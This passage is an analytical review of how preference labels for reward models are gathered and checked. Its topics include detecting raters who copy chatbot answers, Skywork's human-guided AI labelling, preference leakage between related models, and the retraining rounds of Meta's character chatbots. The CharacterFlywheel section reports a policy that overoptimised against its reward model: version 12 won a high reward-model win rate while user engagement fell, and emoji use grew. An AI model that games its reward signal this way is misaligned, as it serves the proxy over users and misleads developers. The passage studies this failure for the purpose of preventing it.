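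Inconsistent chatbot answers can explain the connection that remains. Suppose that for half of the pairs, the chatbot makes the same choice each time the pair is submitted, and for the other half it chooses at random. Two raters who query it separately can then differ only on the second half. The organiser's single answer for each pair doesn't show which half the pair belongs to, so the two AI users would score 0.125 instead of zero. An organiser could reduce that score by querying the chatbot several times about each pair and grouping the pairs by how often it chose A.

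### Tests with simulated cheaters

No public dataset records which raters cheated, so Zhang, Pang and colleagues replaced some of the real raters with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% of raters submitted a model's labels on every pair, up to 20% guessed, and up to 20% gave the most common label on 90% of pairs and guessed on the rest. The researchers calculated the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen real rater scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

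| Method, preference pairs with GPT-4 cheaters | Average AUC | AUC in the worst tenth of runs, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Correlated agreement | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Agreement only where raters differ from the AI | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Statistical model of each rater's errors | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Correlated agreement within AI-label groups | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The new method's advantage was greatest in bad conditions, where the other methods tended to rank cheaters above real raters. It was smaller on the offensive comments, where the new method had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.94 and the best alternative was one to two points behind. With AI labels for half of the items, the new method still beat ordinary correlated agreement in nearly every case.

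An AUC of 0.85 is still too low to justify dismissing people on the score alone. If the scores of honest raters and cheaters follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of honest raters will catch about 43% of cheaters. Among 10,000 contractors of whom 1,000 cheat, this threshold would flag 430 cheaters and 450 honest people. The score is more useful for deciding whose work to examine. The true figures could be somewhat better or worse, since some of the "honest" raters, recruited on Prolific for the original study, may have used AI.

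### Where peer prediction fails

The weaker requirement failed in one case, GPT-4 on the preference pairs, which is the same combination of model and data as in the table of results. Two GPT-4 users shared more information than two people who did not use it (0.256 against 0.225, on a scale twice that of the score above), even after allowing for a third set of GPT-4 labels. The method still worked there, probably because at most a fifth of the raters used GPT-4, so the rule mostly compared each of them with people who did not. If an AI user and a careful rater shared 0.10, a figure chosen for illustration, AI users would start to outscore careful raters once they made up about 45% of the workforce.

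The organiser also has to guess which model the cheaters use. When the guess was wrong, the cheaters' labels often kept much of their connection with human labels. Zhang, Pang and colleagues suggest scoring each rater against several models and keeping the lowest score. Older methods work well if there are few cheaters or each one uses a different model, because the cheaters then stand out from the majority.

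Labels that blend a rater's own judgment with an AI's are a harder problem. The researchers think it unrealistic that a rater would judge carefully and then mix in an AI's answer, since such a rater would be more like a malicious attacker than someone saving effort. But Carol first used AI in a similar way, to check her own work against the guidelines. The researchers prove that some blends can score higher than honest labels when the organiser's AI labels don't fully explain the connection between cheaters. Whether such a blend makes a label worse depends on why the rater changed it, which the organiser can't tell from the score.

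A rater's own preferences can also produce a low score. A careful rater who happens to agree with the chatbot on every pair gets zero, just like someone who copied it, and a rater with unusual preferences may also score close to zero.

The method also needs raters to share some pairs, because a pair rated by only one person cannot contribute to the score. A shared pool like the one OpenAI's summarisation team used would provide this overlap. In the worked example, about 50 shared pairs would be enough to catch 80% of raters who use AI while wrongly flagging 5% of careful raters.

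The number of shared pairs needed rises quickly as chatbots get better at predicting people's choices. Suppose the careful raters still match on 80% of pairs, but both disagree with the chatbot on only 5% instead of 20%. Their score falls from 0.22 to 0.055, and the organiser needs about 500 shared pairs per rater. The strongest model that Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested was GPT-4, which dates from 2023. They warn that if models judge much better than people, the remaining agreement between human raters may come from shared mistakes, which the method would reward.

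## Skywork-Reward-V2 and the planned use of AI labels

A developer who plans to use AI labels knows which model produced them and what instructions it received, and can run the same model on the same pair again later. When a rater secretly uses a chatbot, the organiser has to guess both. Planned AI labelling goes back to Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which a language model chose the less harmful of two answers using a written list of principles, while people still labelled for helpfulness. Researchers now call this approach reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

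A model does not tire, because it judges each pair with no memory of the earlier ones, and many copies can work at once. It is less clear how much human judgment AI labeling still needs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports unusually detailed comparisons on this question.

### Forty million pairs and fewer than twenty people

Researchers at Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public datasets. The pairs were already labeled, but the quality of the labels was uneven. In an early experiment, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the training data hardly improved the reward model. The team therefore tried to find out which labels to trust.

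The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight iterations. Language models described each pair: the task type, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what qualities a good answer needed, and how to decide between the two answers. Raters then checked a small share of the pairs with this description available. They could use search engines and chatbots, but had to make the final judgment themselves.

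Language models labelled other pairs, and a reward model trained on these AI labels took a test on the human-checked pairs. Its mistakes determined which pairs to label next. For each human-checked pair, the software fetched similar pairs from the unchecked pool:

pairs fetched = 8 if the reward model chose wrongly, otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

Here p is the probability that the reward model assigned to the right answer. A correct choice at 90% brought in one new pair, and a correct choice at 60% brought in four. Several language models then labelled the new pairs, with up to eight similar human-checked pairs as examples in the prompt. Each model answered more than once, and the software combined the votes.

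The second stage involved no human annotation. The team trained another reward model only on human-checked pairs and used it to screen the remaining tens of millions of pairs. A pair stayed in the dataset if its existing label agreed with this model and with either the best reward model from the first stage or the language models' label. Across both stages, the team kept 26 million pairs.

Fewer than 20 people together checked 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months. The total was roughly 80,000 to 120,000 pairs, less than half a percent of the 26 million in the final dataset. Checking all of them at the same pace would have taken at least 160 years. Each checked pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70.

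The team then trained eight reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The best, an experimental model that also learned from discarded pairs with their labels swapped, averaged 88.6 on seven benchmarks. The best one trained only on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Since most of the benchmark labels came from models or automatic rules, the researchers also tested agreement with people on a private set of pairs. The model that scored 85.8 matched the human choice 81% of the time, compared with 74% for GPT-4o. A version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 33.2 on four tests before reinforcement learning, 34.4 after training with the better of two older Skywork reward models, and 40.9 after training with the model that scored 85.8.

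### What human checking added

To isolate the effect of human guidance, Liu, Zeng and colleagues filtered the same first-stage data with only language models and a reward model. The table shows average benchmark scores for reward models trained on each version. "Reversed" means the team also used the discarded pairs, with their labels swapped.

| Training data | After 1 iteration | After 8 iterations |
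|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Filtered without human guidance | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| Filtered without human guidance, plus reversed | 71.0 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus reversed | 77.0 | 83.0 |

The paper puts the benefit of human guidance at eight to nine points, but this includes the reversed pairs, and the benefit for filtering alone is about five points. Reversing the discarded labels added four points with human guidance and almost nothing without it, presumably because the unguided models often misjudged which labels were backwards. The comparison may understate the human contribution, since the unguided version apparently used a reward model produced by the human-guided process.

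A smaller experiment complicates the case for human checking, because raters helped little without assistance. Labels from raters who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when raters also had the AI-written descriptions, and to 3.2 when they could use search engines and chatbots as well. Each group of labels covered different pairs, which alone could shift scores by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from unaided raters may be zero. In a separate test, filtering by language models alone added only 0.1 points. The paper's term "human annotation" refers to labeling by people with AI assistance.

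The agreement figures fit this reading. The researchers relabelled the human-checked pairs in several ways and counted how often the new labels matched the old.

| Who relabelled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models guided by similar human-checked pairs | 93% | 84% |

Measuring agreement with the original labels favours the last row, because those labels came from people who used AI tools and followed the same guidelines, and the examples in the prompt came from the same set. The 93% agreement therefore shows that the models could reproduce the project's standard, but not that the standard was right. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) also reports that including human labels in the prompt makes AI judges agree more with carefully checked labels and with one another. In its most favourable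 condition, however, the prompt included human labels for the response being judged.

Skywork's best evidence is an audit of the second stage. People agreed with 86% of the labels that the filter kept and with 92% of those it reversed. When the team filtered with two older reward models instead, the figures were 71% and 60%. Used alone, the reward model trained only on human-checked pairs did nearly as well as the full filter (84% and 88%) and clearly better than the one trained on AI labels (78% and 79%). If the 86% holds across the dataset, people would disagree with about 3.6 million of its 26 million labels, though they would also disagree with some of each other's.

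The labelling models dated from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones might need less guidance. An ensemble of the project's own language models already averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks when it judged the pairs directly. This matched the best reward model trained only on the 26 million pairs but was below the experimental reward model's 88.6. The ensemble did better than both reward models on questions with a correct answer and worse on subjective ones.

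### How often AI labels match human ones

In a widely cited comparison, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) report in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* that trained in-house experts and raters hired from the public agreed on 70% of 209 pairs, with a tie as a third option. They also report that GPT-4 agreed with the experts 64% of the time and with the outside raters 44% of the time, but on only 85 pairs, which staff had picked with a focus on cases where the two human groups disagreed. When the two groups disagree, GPT-4 can match at most one of them, so both figures are lower than they would be on ordinary pairs, and neither is comparable with the 70%. The gap between them does suggest that GPT-4 was closer to the experts.

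Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 students label 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's 2022 dataset, two students to a pair. The students made the same choice 59% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.40. The researchers also derived labels from small language models (up to 8 billion parameters) by checking which answer was more predictable to each model. Most pairings of models agreed with a kappa above 0.8, but the models agreed only moderately with people. The answer pairs on which the models disagreed with each other were almost never the ones on which the students disagreed. A developer who sent people only the pairs on which these models disagreed would miss most of the pairs that people find contentious.

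Later models come closer to people, at least on narrower questions than which answer is better. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and an AI judge agreed 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71) on whether answers broke a specific rule, about as often as people agreed with each other. On emotional support, a subject where training matters, AI judges can agree with experts more closely than lay raters do. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two AI judges agreed with the average of two experts at a kappa of 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the quality being rated, compared with 0.41 to 0.53 for the average lay rating.

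People and models can choose the same label for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared ethical judgments by people and models. Three leading models matched the human majority on 88 to 89% of labels, but people and models gave different moral grounds for their choices. The leading models also agreed with each other more (91%) than people did (88%). If a reward model is trained only on the labels, the difference in reasons may appear only on new questions where those reasons lead to different answers.

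Models may also use a rating scale differently from people. In a study by Broukhim and colleagues, GPT-4o rated the text replies about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale than the people who had held the conversations. New human readers differed from those people by less than half a point. A difference as large as GPT-4o's would matter if a developer used a fixed score to separate good answers from bad.

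### Errors repeated across millions of labels

Suppose one of 100 human raters always picks the longer answer. On pairs where the others split evenly, the longer answer wins 50.5% of the labels, and the reward model scores it 0.02 higher. If a single model labels everything and picks the longer answer 60% of the time, the reward model scores the longer answer 0.41 higher. The labeling model's bias is much weaker than the rater's, but it affects every pair, and more labels from the same model would have the same bias.

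Adding other models helps less than the number of votes suggests, because models make many of the same mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The errors of two models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model and the majority vote of three people. If k judges are equally accurate and each pair of them has an error correlation of ρ, their average is worth this many independent judges:

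k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

At a correlation of 0.60, five models are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and adding more models can never raise that above 1.7. The correlation may differ for preference labels, but people added more new information than a second model did here. A perfect rule for choosing between the two models' answers would have been right 75% of the time, compared with 78 to 79% for a perfect rule for choosing between a model's answer and the human majority's.

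AI labels can also drift. A model's standard is stable while the model and its instructions stay the same, but it can change suddenly when either is replaced. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) used GPT-5.4 as a judge in research on improving user interfaces. The judge agreed with the human majority at a kappa of 0.40, which rose to 0.48 after the researchers added one sentence asking for conservative judgments. Switching to GPT-5.5 raised it to 0.59, compared with 0.72 between experts. Both changes improved agreement, but a reward model trained on labels from before and after such a change would learn a mixture of two standards.

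During the Skywork project, the team replaced its weaker labelling models and added newer ones, some of which could search the web. Some of the improvement between iterations may therefore have come from better labelling models rather than human guidance.

### Favour towards related models

Developers often use one language model both to write training answers for a smaller model, called the student, and to judge the student afterwards. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) found that judges tend to favour their own students. The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, trained a separate student on each set of answers, and asked the same three models to compare the students.

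For two judges, A and B, their leakage score is:

score = ½ × [(W_AA − M_A) / M_A + (W_BB − M_B) / M_B]

W_AA is the win rate that judge A gives its own student, and M_A is the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. W_BB and M_B are the same quantities for B. If each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other student 40%, the score is 20%.

| Pair of judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
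|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The near-zero scores in the last row could mean either that GPT-4o and Llama were impartial or that they had the same preferences and favoured the same student, because the score measures only how far two judges differ. Both large effects involve Gemini, which may simply have had the most distinctive preferences of the three.

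The bias was weaker when the judge was less closely related to the student's teacher. For GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral students, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series, and to 2.8% when they were older models from the same families. The students seemed to pick up their teachers' style. Judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained for the task identified the right student 82% of the time. In a later experiment, rewriting the answers to remove stylistic differences cut the GPT and Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%.

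These numbers concern judges in evaluations, not reward models, and most come from students trained to imitate a model's answers. When Li, Sun and colleagues instead trained students on the models' preference labels, using direct preference optimisation, the score was only 5.2%. This result is the closest to the use of AI labels described here, but it rests on one pair of judges and one type of student. The danger is probably greater when the same family of models writes the policy's training answers, labels its preferences and evaluates the result, because each step would favour the same style and the evaluation would count that style as quality.

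On pairs with human labels, the researchers measured how much more often GPT-4's errors as a judge favoured its student models than competing models. Telling GPT-4 about this bias in the prompt did not reduce it: it was 17.8 points before the change and 18.3 after. An adjustment based on a separate set of examples lowered it to 7.3 points.

### When AI helps a human rater

A developer can give raters an AI assistant instead of replacing them. In 2024, OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model that wrote critiques of ChatGPT's code for human reviewers. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

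Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a task with checkable answers, in which raters judged whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses were accurate. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and the raters' majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using human labels for those sentences and AI labels for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the reported gain is probably a little too high.

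They then tried ten forms of assistance for the raters. Raters relied too much on the assistant when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but not when it showed only search results and quotations. With this evidence alone, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, which implies that raters were right on about 85% of the difficult sentences. But as raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of assistance that pushed them towards a verdict made them less accurate.

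The larger study by Shi and colleagues shows how overall accuracy can hide over-reliance. One kind of assistance gave raters up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short rationale. Another divided the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers the model was confident about. The first barely changed the human majority's accuracy (61.7%, compared with 62.5% without help), and the second raised it to 64.5%. But on items the model got wrong when working alone, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the first kind and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the second. Gains on items the model got right offset these losses.

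The study did not assign assistance in a way that proves it caused the change, but the raters' behaviour suggests that it did. When the model's preferred answer was wrong and another option was right, raters who chose a listed option picked the right one only 11% of the time on one dataset and 16% on another, although they could not see which answer the model preferred. Apparently, a plausible wrong answer with a reason attached was enough to persuade them. Across 260 set-ups, the best rule for dividing the work between people and models was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two alone.

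Assistance can also make raters agree for the wrong reason. In a small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI-written critique, and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The trial is too small to be more than an illustration, but an organiser who judged quality by agreement would see an improvement whether or not the critique was right.

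To detect over-reliance on the assistant, an organiser needs gold questions that the assistant gets wrong. Selecting gold questions by a reward model's confidence would rarely produce such questions.

### Checking the labels of a model

Several checks designed for people reveal little about a model. A model run without randomness repeats its mistakes exactly, so its self-agreement is perfect regardless of its accuracy. Agreement between models can also mislead. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two leading models from different companies agreed on labels for research abstracts with a kappa of 0.60, three times the kappa between the two human readers, but neither model agreed nearly as well with the professional annotators.

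Human audits are more informative, and the number of pairs they require does not grow with the dataset. If people dispute 14% of AI labels, as in Skywork's audit, about 1,160 randomly chosen pairs are enough to estimate the rate to within two percentage points. At Skywork's highest price per pair, that would cost around $800. But a random sample contains too few examples of rare tasks to reveal much about them. Role-playing made up 0.37% of Skywork's data, so only about four of the 1,160 pairs would involve it. An organiser who cares about role-playing has to sample it separately. The auditors should also choose the response they prefer before they see the AI label, and without using a chatbot, or the audit may only measure how persuasive the model is.

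AI scores can help decide how many people should rate each pair of replies. Broukhim and colleagues propose using two raters when the AI's scores for two text replies differ by more than 23 points and three when the gap is smaller, which would save about a third of the cost on the clearer pairs. A few of the clearer pairs should still go to extra raters in case the AI's scores strongly favor the wrong reply.

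Using several labelling models helps most when they come from different families and when none of them wrote the policy's training answers or will judge the finished policy. Even then, the models' errors are correlated, so people still need to occasionally check the labels they all agree on.

Finally, a developer can keep the model version and the instructions fixed for the whole project. This is easy with a model whose weights the developer can store, but a company that offers a model over the internet may withdraw it. Li, Sun and colleagues had to use Gemini 2.0 for one of their later experiments because Gemini 1.5 was no longer available. If the model has to be replaced, the old and new models can both label the same 1,000 pairs before the switch. This would cost $100 at five cents a label, the figure Skywork's researchers use in a budgeting example. Comparing the labels would show whether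 the new model chooses longer answers more often, for instance, or calls more pairs a tie.

Freezing a labelling model also has drawbacks. The policy improves from round to round while the labeller does not, so the comparisons become harder for the labeller, as they did for Meta's raters. The labeller's systematic errors also stay the same, so the policy can overoptimise against them in every round.

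## Fifteen rounds of training Meta's character chatbots

Developers such as Meta's Llama 2 team retrain their reward models as new batches of preference data arrive, but few have published how well a reward model trained on one round's labels scores the next round's answers. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures for Meta's character chatbots.

The product, AI Studio, lets people chat with AI characters on Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. Meta launched it in the United States in July 2024 and let anyone design a character (Meta, 2024). Early examples included a cooking adviser and a dog that gives affirmations. Nie and colleagues trained 15 versions of the underlying model, starting from Llama 3.1. They released seven internally before the launch and eight to the public by March 2025. In August 2026, Meta stopped letting people create or edit characters,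 though existing ones stayed active.

### From chat logs to the next version

Each cycle began with conversations that users and internal testers had held with the latest version. Software removed conversations with privacy or safety problems, thinned out near-duplicates and adjusted the mix. For example, at least 10% of the samples had to be the first turn of a conversation, and no character could supply more than 3%. After raters had labelled the samples, the researchers trained reward models on all the labels so far. They used these models to pick training examples for the policy and to score its replies during reinforcement learning. Finally, they ran a week-long A/B test, which randomly gave some users the new version and others the current one.

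For some labels, raters read a finished conversation and compared possible final replies. For others, they chatted with a character and compared two replies at each turn. In both cases they chose the more engaging reply. They also answered questions about faults, such as whether a reply refused a harmless request or repeated a stock phrase, and sometimes rewrote poor replies. To keep the reward models from learning superficial preferences, the researchers filtered the pairs by how much the two replies differed in length and number of emojis.

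Nie and colleagues do not report the number of raters, their pay, their rate of agreement or any results on gold questions. Smith (2025), in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, describes some raters Meta hired through the platforms Alignerr and Outlier. Four of them told Business Insider that they saw more unredacted personal data on Meta's projects than on similar projects for other companies. These raters may have worked on products other than the character chatbots, since Nie and colleagues write that their filters removed identifying information before raters saw the conversations.

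### Accuracy on the next batch

Between September and December 2024, the researchers trained four reward models, each on all the labels up to a certain date, and tested every model on four batches. The table shows how often each model gave the rater's chosen reply the higher score. The first figure in each cell is for finished conversations and the second is for live chat.

| Trained on labels up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
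|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% / 60.8% | 57.2% / 50.3% | 55.8% / 50.0% | 57.5% / 51.3% |
| 18 October | 71.5% / 63.4% | 72.1% / 64.4% | 55.7% / 51.0% | 55.5% / 52.1% |
| 18 November | 73.2% / 64.5% | 74.3% / 62.4% | 72.5% / 62.8% | 61.9% / 54.6% |
| 29 December | 74.2% / 64.4% | 73.5% / 63.1% | 75.4% / 64.8% | 74.2% / 66.9% |

For finished conversations, each model matched about 72 to 74% of the labels in the newest batch of its training data. On later batches it matched 56 to 62% for finished conversations and 50 to 55% for live chat, the latter little better than chance. The October model matched 64.4% of October's live-chat labels, compared with 50.3% for the September model, so the later labels were not simply noise.

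During reinforcement learning, the policy moves from replies like those in the last batch towards replies like those in the next. The reward model's accuracy in use is therefore probably between the two sets of figures. A developer who tested the reward model only on the batches in its training data would overestimate its accuracy.

### New answers, new questions or new raters

At least three things could have changed between batches. Each batch dates from one week before the release of a new version (versions 10 to 13), so its replies probably came from more recent models than those in the batch before. The conversations also changed, because characters could draw pictures on request from version 9 and unprompted from version 10. The raters may also have changed, or applied a different standard. The table cannot separate these causes.

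New replies alone can make a reward model less accurate. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, kept the questions and the labelling standard fixed by replacing raters with a program. The policy in their toy task chose points on a plane. The reward model was accurate on the first policy's choices but became inaccurate as the policy changed, and the true reward rose and then fell. They then retrained the reward model on the same labels, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy was likely to produce, which restored its accuracy near the current policy.

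Their evidence from language models is less direct. On a summarisation task, the full method raised the policy's win rate against reference summaries from 59.6% to 71.7%. But the method also penalises distance from a more recent policy instead of from the starting model. That change alone raised the win rate to 67.5%, so most of the gain may not have come from a more accurate reward model.

It is difficult to measure whether the conversations had become harder to judge. Nie and colleagues found that lower reward-model scores, which the Llama 2 team had taken as a sign of harder prompts, were unreliable. Longer conversations got lower scores, and choosing prompts by low scores gave role-play and romantic chats four times their proper share. The researchers instead looked for prompts whose replies varied widely in score.

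In a separate test, the researchers trained the same model in two ways, using prompts from conversations with either the latest version or earlier ones. Users who got the model trained on the recent prompts were 10.6% more active. This supports keeping prompts up to date but does not explain why the reward models lost accuracy.

Nie and colleagues changed the guidelines as little as possible, and they believe this kept the raters' standard consistent. They point out that adding new batches did not make the reward models worse on old ones, as conflicting labels might have, and that accuracy on all the finished conversations together rose from 65.2% with the September model to 74.6% with the December model.

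Both results are weaker evidence than they seem. If replies from different versions are easy to tell apart, a large reward model can learn a different standard for each batch without losing accuracy on any of them. The overall accuracy rose mainly because the December model had trained on batches that the September model had not. On the September batch alone, accuracy rose only from 72.5% to 74.2%.

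As in Anthropic's weekly rounds, having later raters relabel some early pairs would test more directly whether the raters' standard had changed. December's raters could also compare pairs of replies that the current version writes to September's conversations, which would show the effect of new replies alone. About 340 pairs of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the September reward model's accuracy from 72% to 62%.

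### One label for training, three for testing

The researchers also tested whether several labels per pair improve a reward model. Three raters independently judged each pair, drawn from user traffic. The researchers trained one reward model only on pairs where all three raters agreed, another on all the labels, including conflicting ones, and a third on one randomly chosen label per pair. They tested each model on single random labels and on unanimous ones.

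| Training labels | Accuracy on single labels | Accuracy on unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
| None ("not trained") | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All three labels | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label | 60.2% | 71.0% |

The "not trained" model was probably an earlier reward model, since a model that had learned nothing about preferences would be right about half the time.

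The three kinds of training data worked about equally well. One label per pair costs a third as much as three, so a developer could spend the savings on more pairs. Nie and colleagues caution that engagement is subjective and that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement among raters.

The choice of test labels mattered much more. On unanimous labels, every trained model was about four points more accurate than the untrained one, while on single labels only one trained model showed any gain. Reward models that read both replies together gained five to six points on unanimous labels and 1.5 to 2.4 points on single ones, so single labels can show improvement, but less clearly.

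A rough calculation shows why. If the untrained model guessed at random on pairs where raters disagreed, then about 54% of the pairs must have been unanimous:

0.54 × 66.8% + 0.46 × 50% = 59%

A gain of four points on the unanimous pairs would then be a gain of only about two points on the full set. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting the improvement, a test would need about 8,100 single-label pairs, compared with 2,100 unanimous ones.

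Nie and colleagues conclude that testing on labels from several raters is essential. That is reasonable when the size of the test set is fixed, but less clear when the budget is fixed. Finding 2,100 unanimous pairs would take nearly 12,000 labels, because each pair needs three labels and almost half the pairs would be discarded. A unanimous test set also leaves out the pairs on which people's tastes differ.

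This experiment also gives a reason to question the earlier table. Training on new labels raised accuracy on single labels by at most 2.4 points here, while in the batch comparison, adding a batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch by 12 to 17 points. This experiment used only a subset of the data, which may explain the difference. But Nie and colleagues do not say how they separated training pairs from test pairs within each batch. A live chat produces a pair at every turn, so if turns from one chat were in both sets, a model could have learned what that rater liked. Some of the apparent loss of accuracy on later batches would then be due to an inflated starting figure.

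### How version 12 failed

Before releasing a version, the researchers calculated its reward-model win rate, the share of prompts on which the reward model preferred its reply to the previous version's. In the A/B tests, they measured success by two kinds of engagement:

breadth = average share of days on which a user was active

depth = total activity / number of users with any activity

The table shows the results for the public versions. Engagement figures are percentage changes relative to the users in the comparison group.

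| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

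Version 12, released in November 2024, had the highest win rate on user traffic and the lowest on internal traffic. Breadth barely changed, and depth fell by 2.9% (95% interval −5.6% to −0.2%). Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the policy towards replies that the reward model could not judge reliably. They thought the policy had adapted too closely to the kind of user traffic the reward model was trained on.

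Random errors in the reward model are unlikely to explain version 12's win rate of 70.7%. In the table's best result for a later batch, the reward model picks the reply that raters prefer 62% of the time. If its errors were random, a model with that accuracy would give a new version a win rate of only 62%, even if raters preferred the new version's reply to every prompt. The higher win rate suggests that the reward model systematically favoured something about version 12. This argument is approximate, because accuracy would be several points higher if measured against unanimous labels.

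The raters may not have caused this error. The researchers had also trained models to predict users' behaviour, such as whether someone would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. They later decided not to use these predictions as rewards in reinforcement learning, partly because of "failure of the V12 experiment", which suggests that version 12 may have trained on them. The predictions were also biased. For example, people often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and farewells are common.

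The role of emojis is also uncertain. Nie and colleagues describe a sharp rise in emoji use in versions 11 and 12, which they took as a sign of excessive optimisation. But their appendix reports emojis in 15.9% of replies in version 11 and 16.7% in version 12, well below the 27.8% in version 1. The figures for unnecessary refusals also differ between the main text and the appendix, so the two sets of figures may come from different prompts.

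### A ceiling on the win rate

After version 12, the researchers set a ceiling of 65% on the reward-model win rate, with 60% as the ideal. They also began to treat a large gap between win rates on user traffic and internal traffic as a warning.

The gap distinguishes version 12, the clear failure, from the other releases better than the ceiling does. The gap was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other public version. A 65% ceiling on user traffic would also have blocked versions 11 and 14, which were among the most successful. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, although version 14's win rate on user traffic was 68.1%. They may have meant its win rate of 64.0% under the reward model that takes both replies together as input. Neither rule has been tested much, because only one of the eight releases clearly failed.

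They probably would not have noticed the problem by checking the reward model's accuracy on the next batch. The November model was more accurate on the December batch than earlier models had been on their next batches, even though the December batch probably included replies from version 12.

### What chosen replies have in common

To catch unwanted habits earlier, the researchers track features such as length, lists, emojis and phrases like "I feel like". They compare how often each feature appears in chosen and rejected replies, and in replies the reward model accepts or rejects as training examples. They also check the policy's output after each stage of training to find where a habit began.

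Small differences between chosen and rejected replies can matter. Suppose that in 2,000 of 10,000 pairs, only one reply contains an emoji, and that raters choose it in 1,200 of them. Emojis are then only four percentage points more common among chosen replies than among rejected ones. But raters chose the reply with an emoji in 60% of those 2,000 pairs, so the reward model may learn to score such replies 0.41 higher. Whether that is a fault depends on why raters chose those replies, which may also have been friendlier or funnier.

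When emoji use became excessive, the researchers revised the rating guidelines and changed the mix of training data for versions 13 to 15. The correction was reasonable, but it is in some tension with their policy of keeping guidelines steady. If raters begin to penalise emojis they used to accept, old and new labels will conflict.

Changing the labels may not be enough either. In one experiment, the researchers removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so it could not reward emojis directly. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. The researchers concluded that the policy was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation, and began cleaning up the training prompts as well. The reward model might also have favoured a cheerful style that tends to come with emojis, even when the emojis themselves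 were removed.

More labels did help with another systematic error, the reward model's bias towards English replies to people who wrote in Hindi. The researchers collected extra preference pairs and added examples to the policy's training data. On a difficult test set, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%.

### Engagement and users' interests

Accurate labels alone would not have made these chatbots good for their users, because the raters' task was to choose the more engaging reply. The A/B tests did not test for this benefit either, since people can spend more time with a chatbot for bad reasons. Depth can even rise when people leave. If half the users send ten messages a week and half send two, the average is six. If those who send two quit, the average rises to ten. Breadth would fall, which is a good reason to report both measures.

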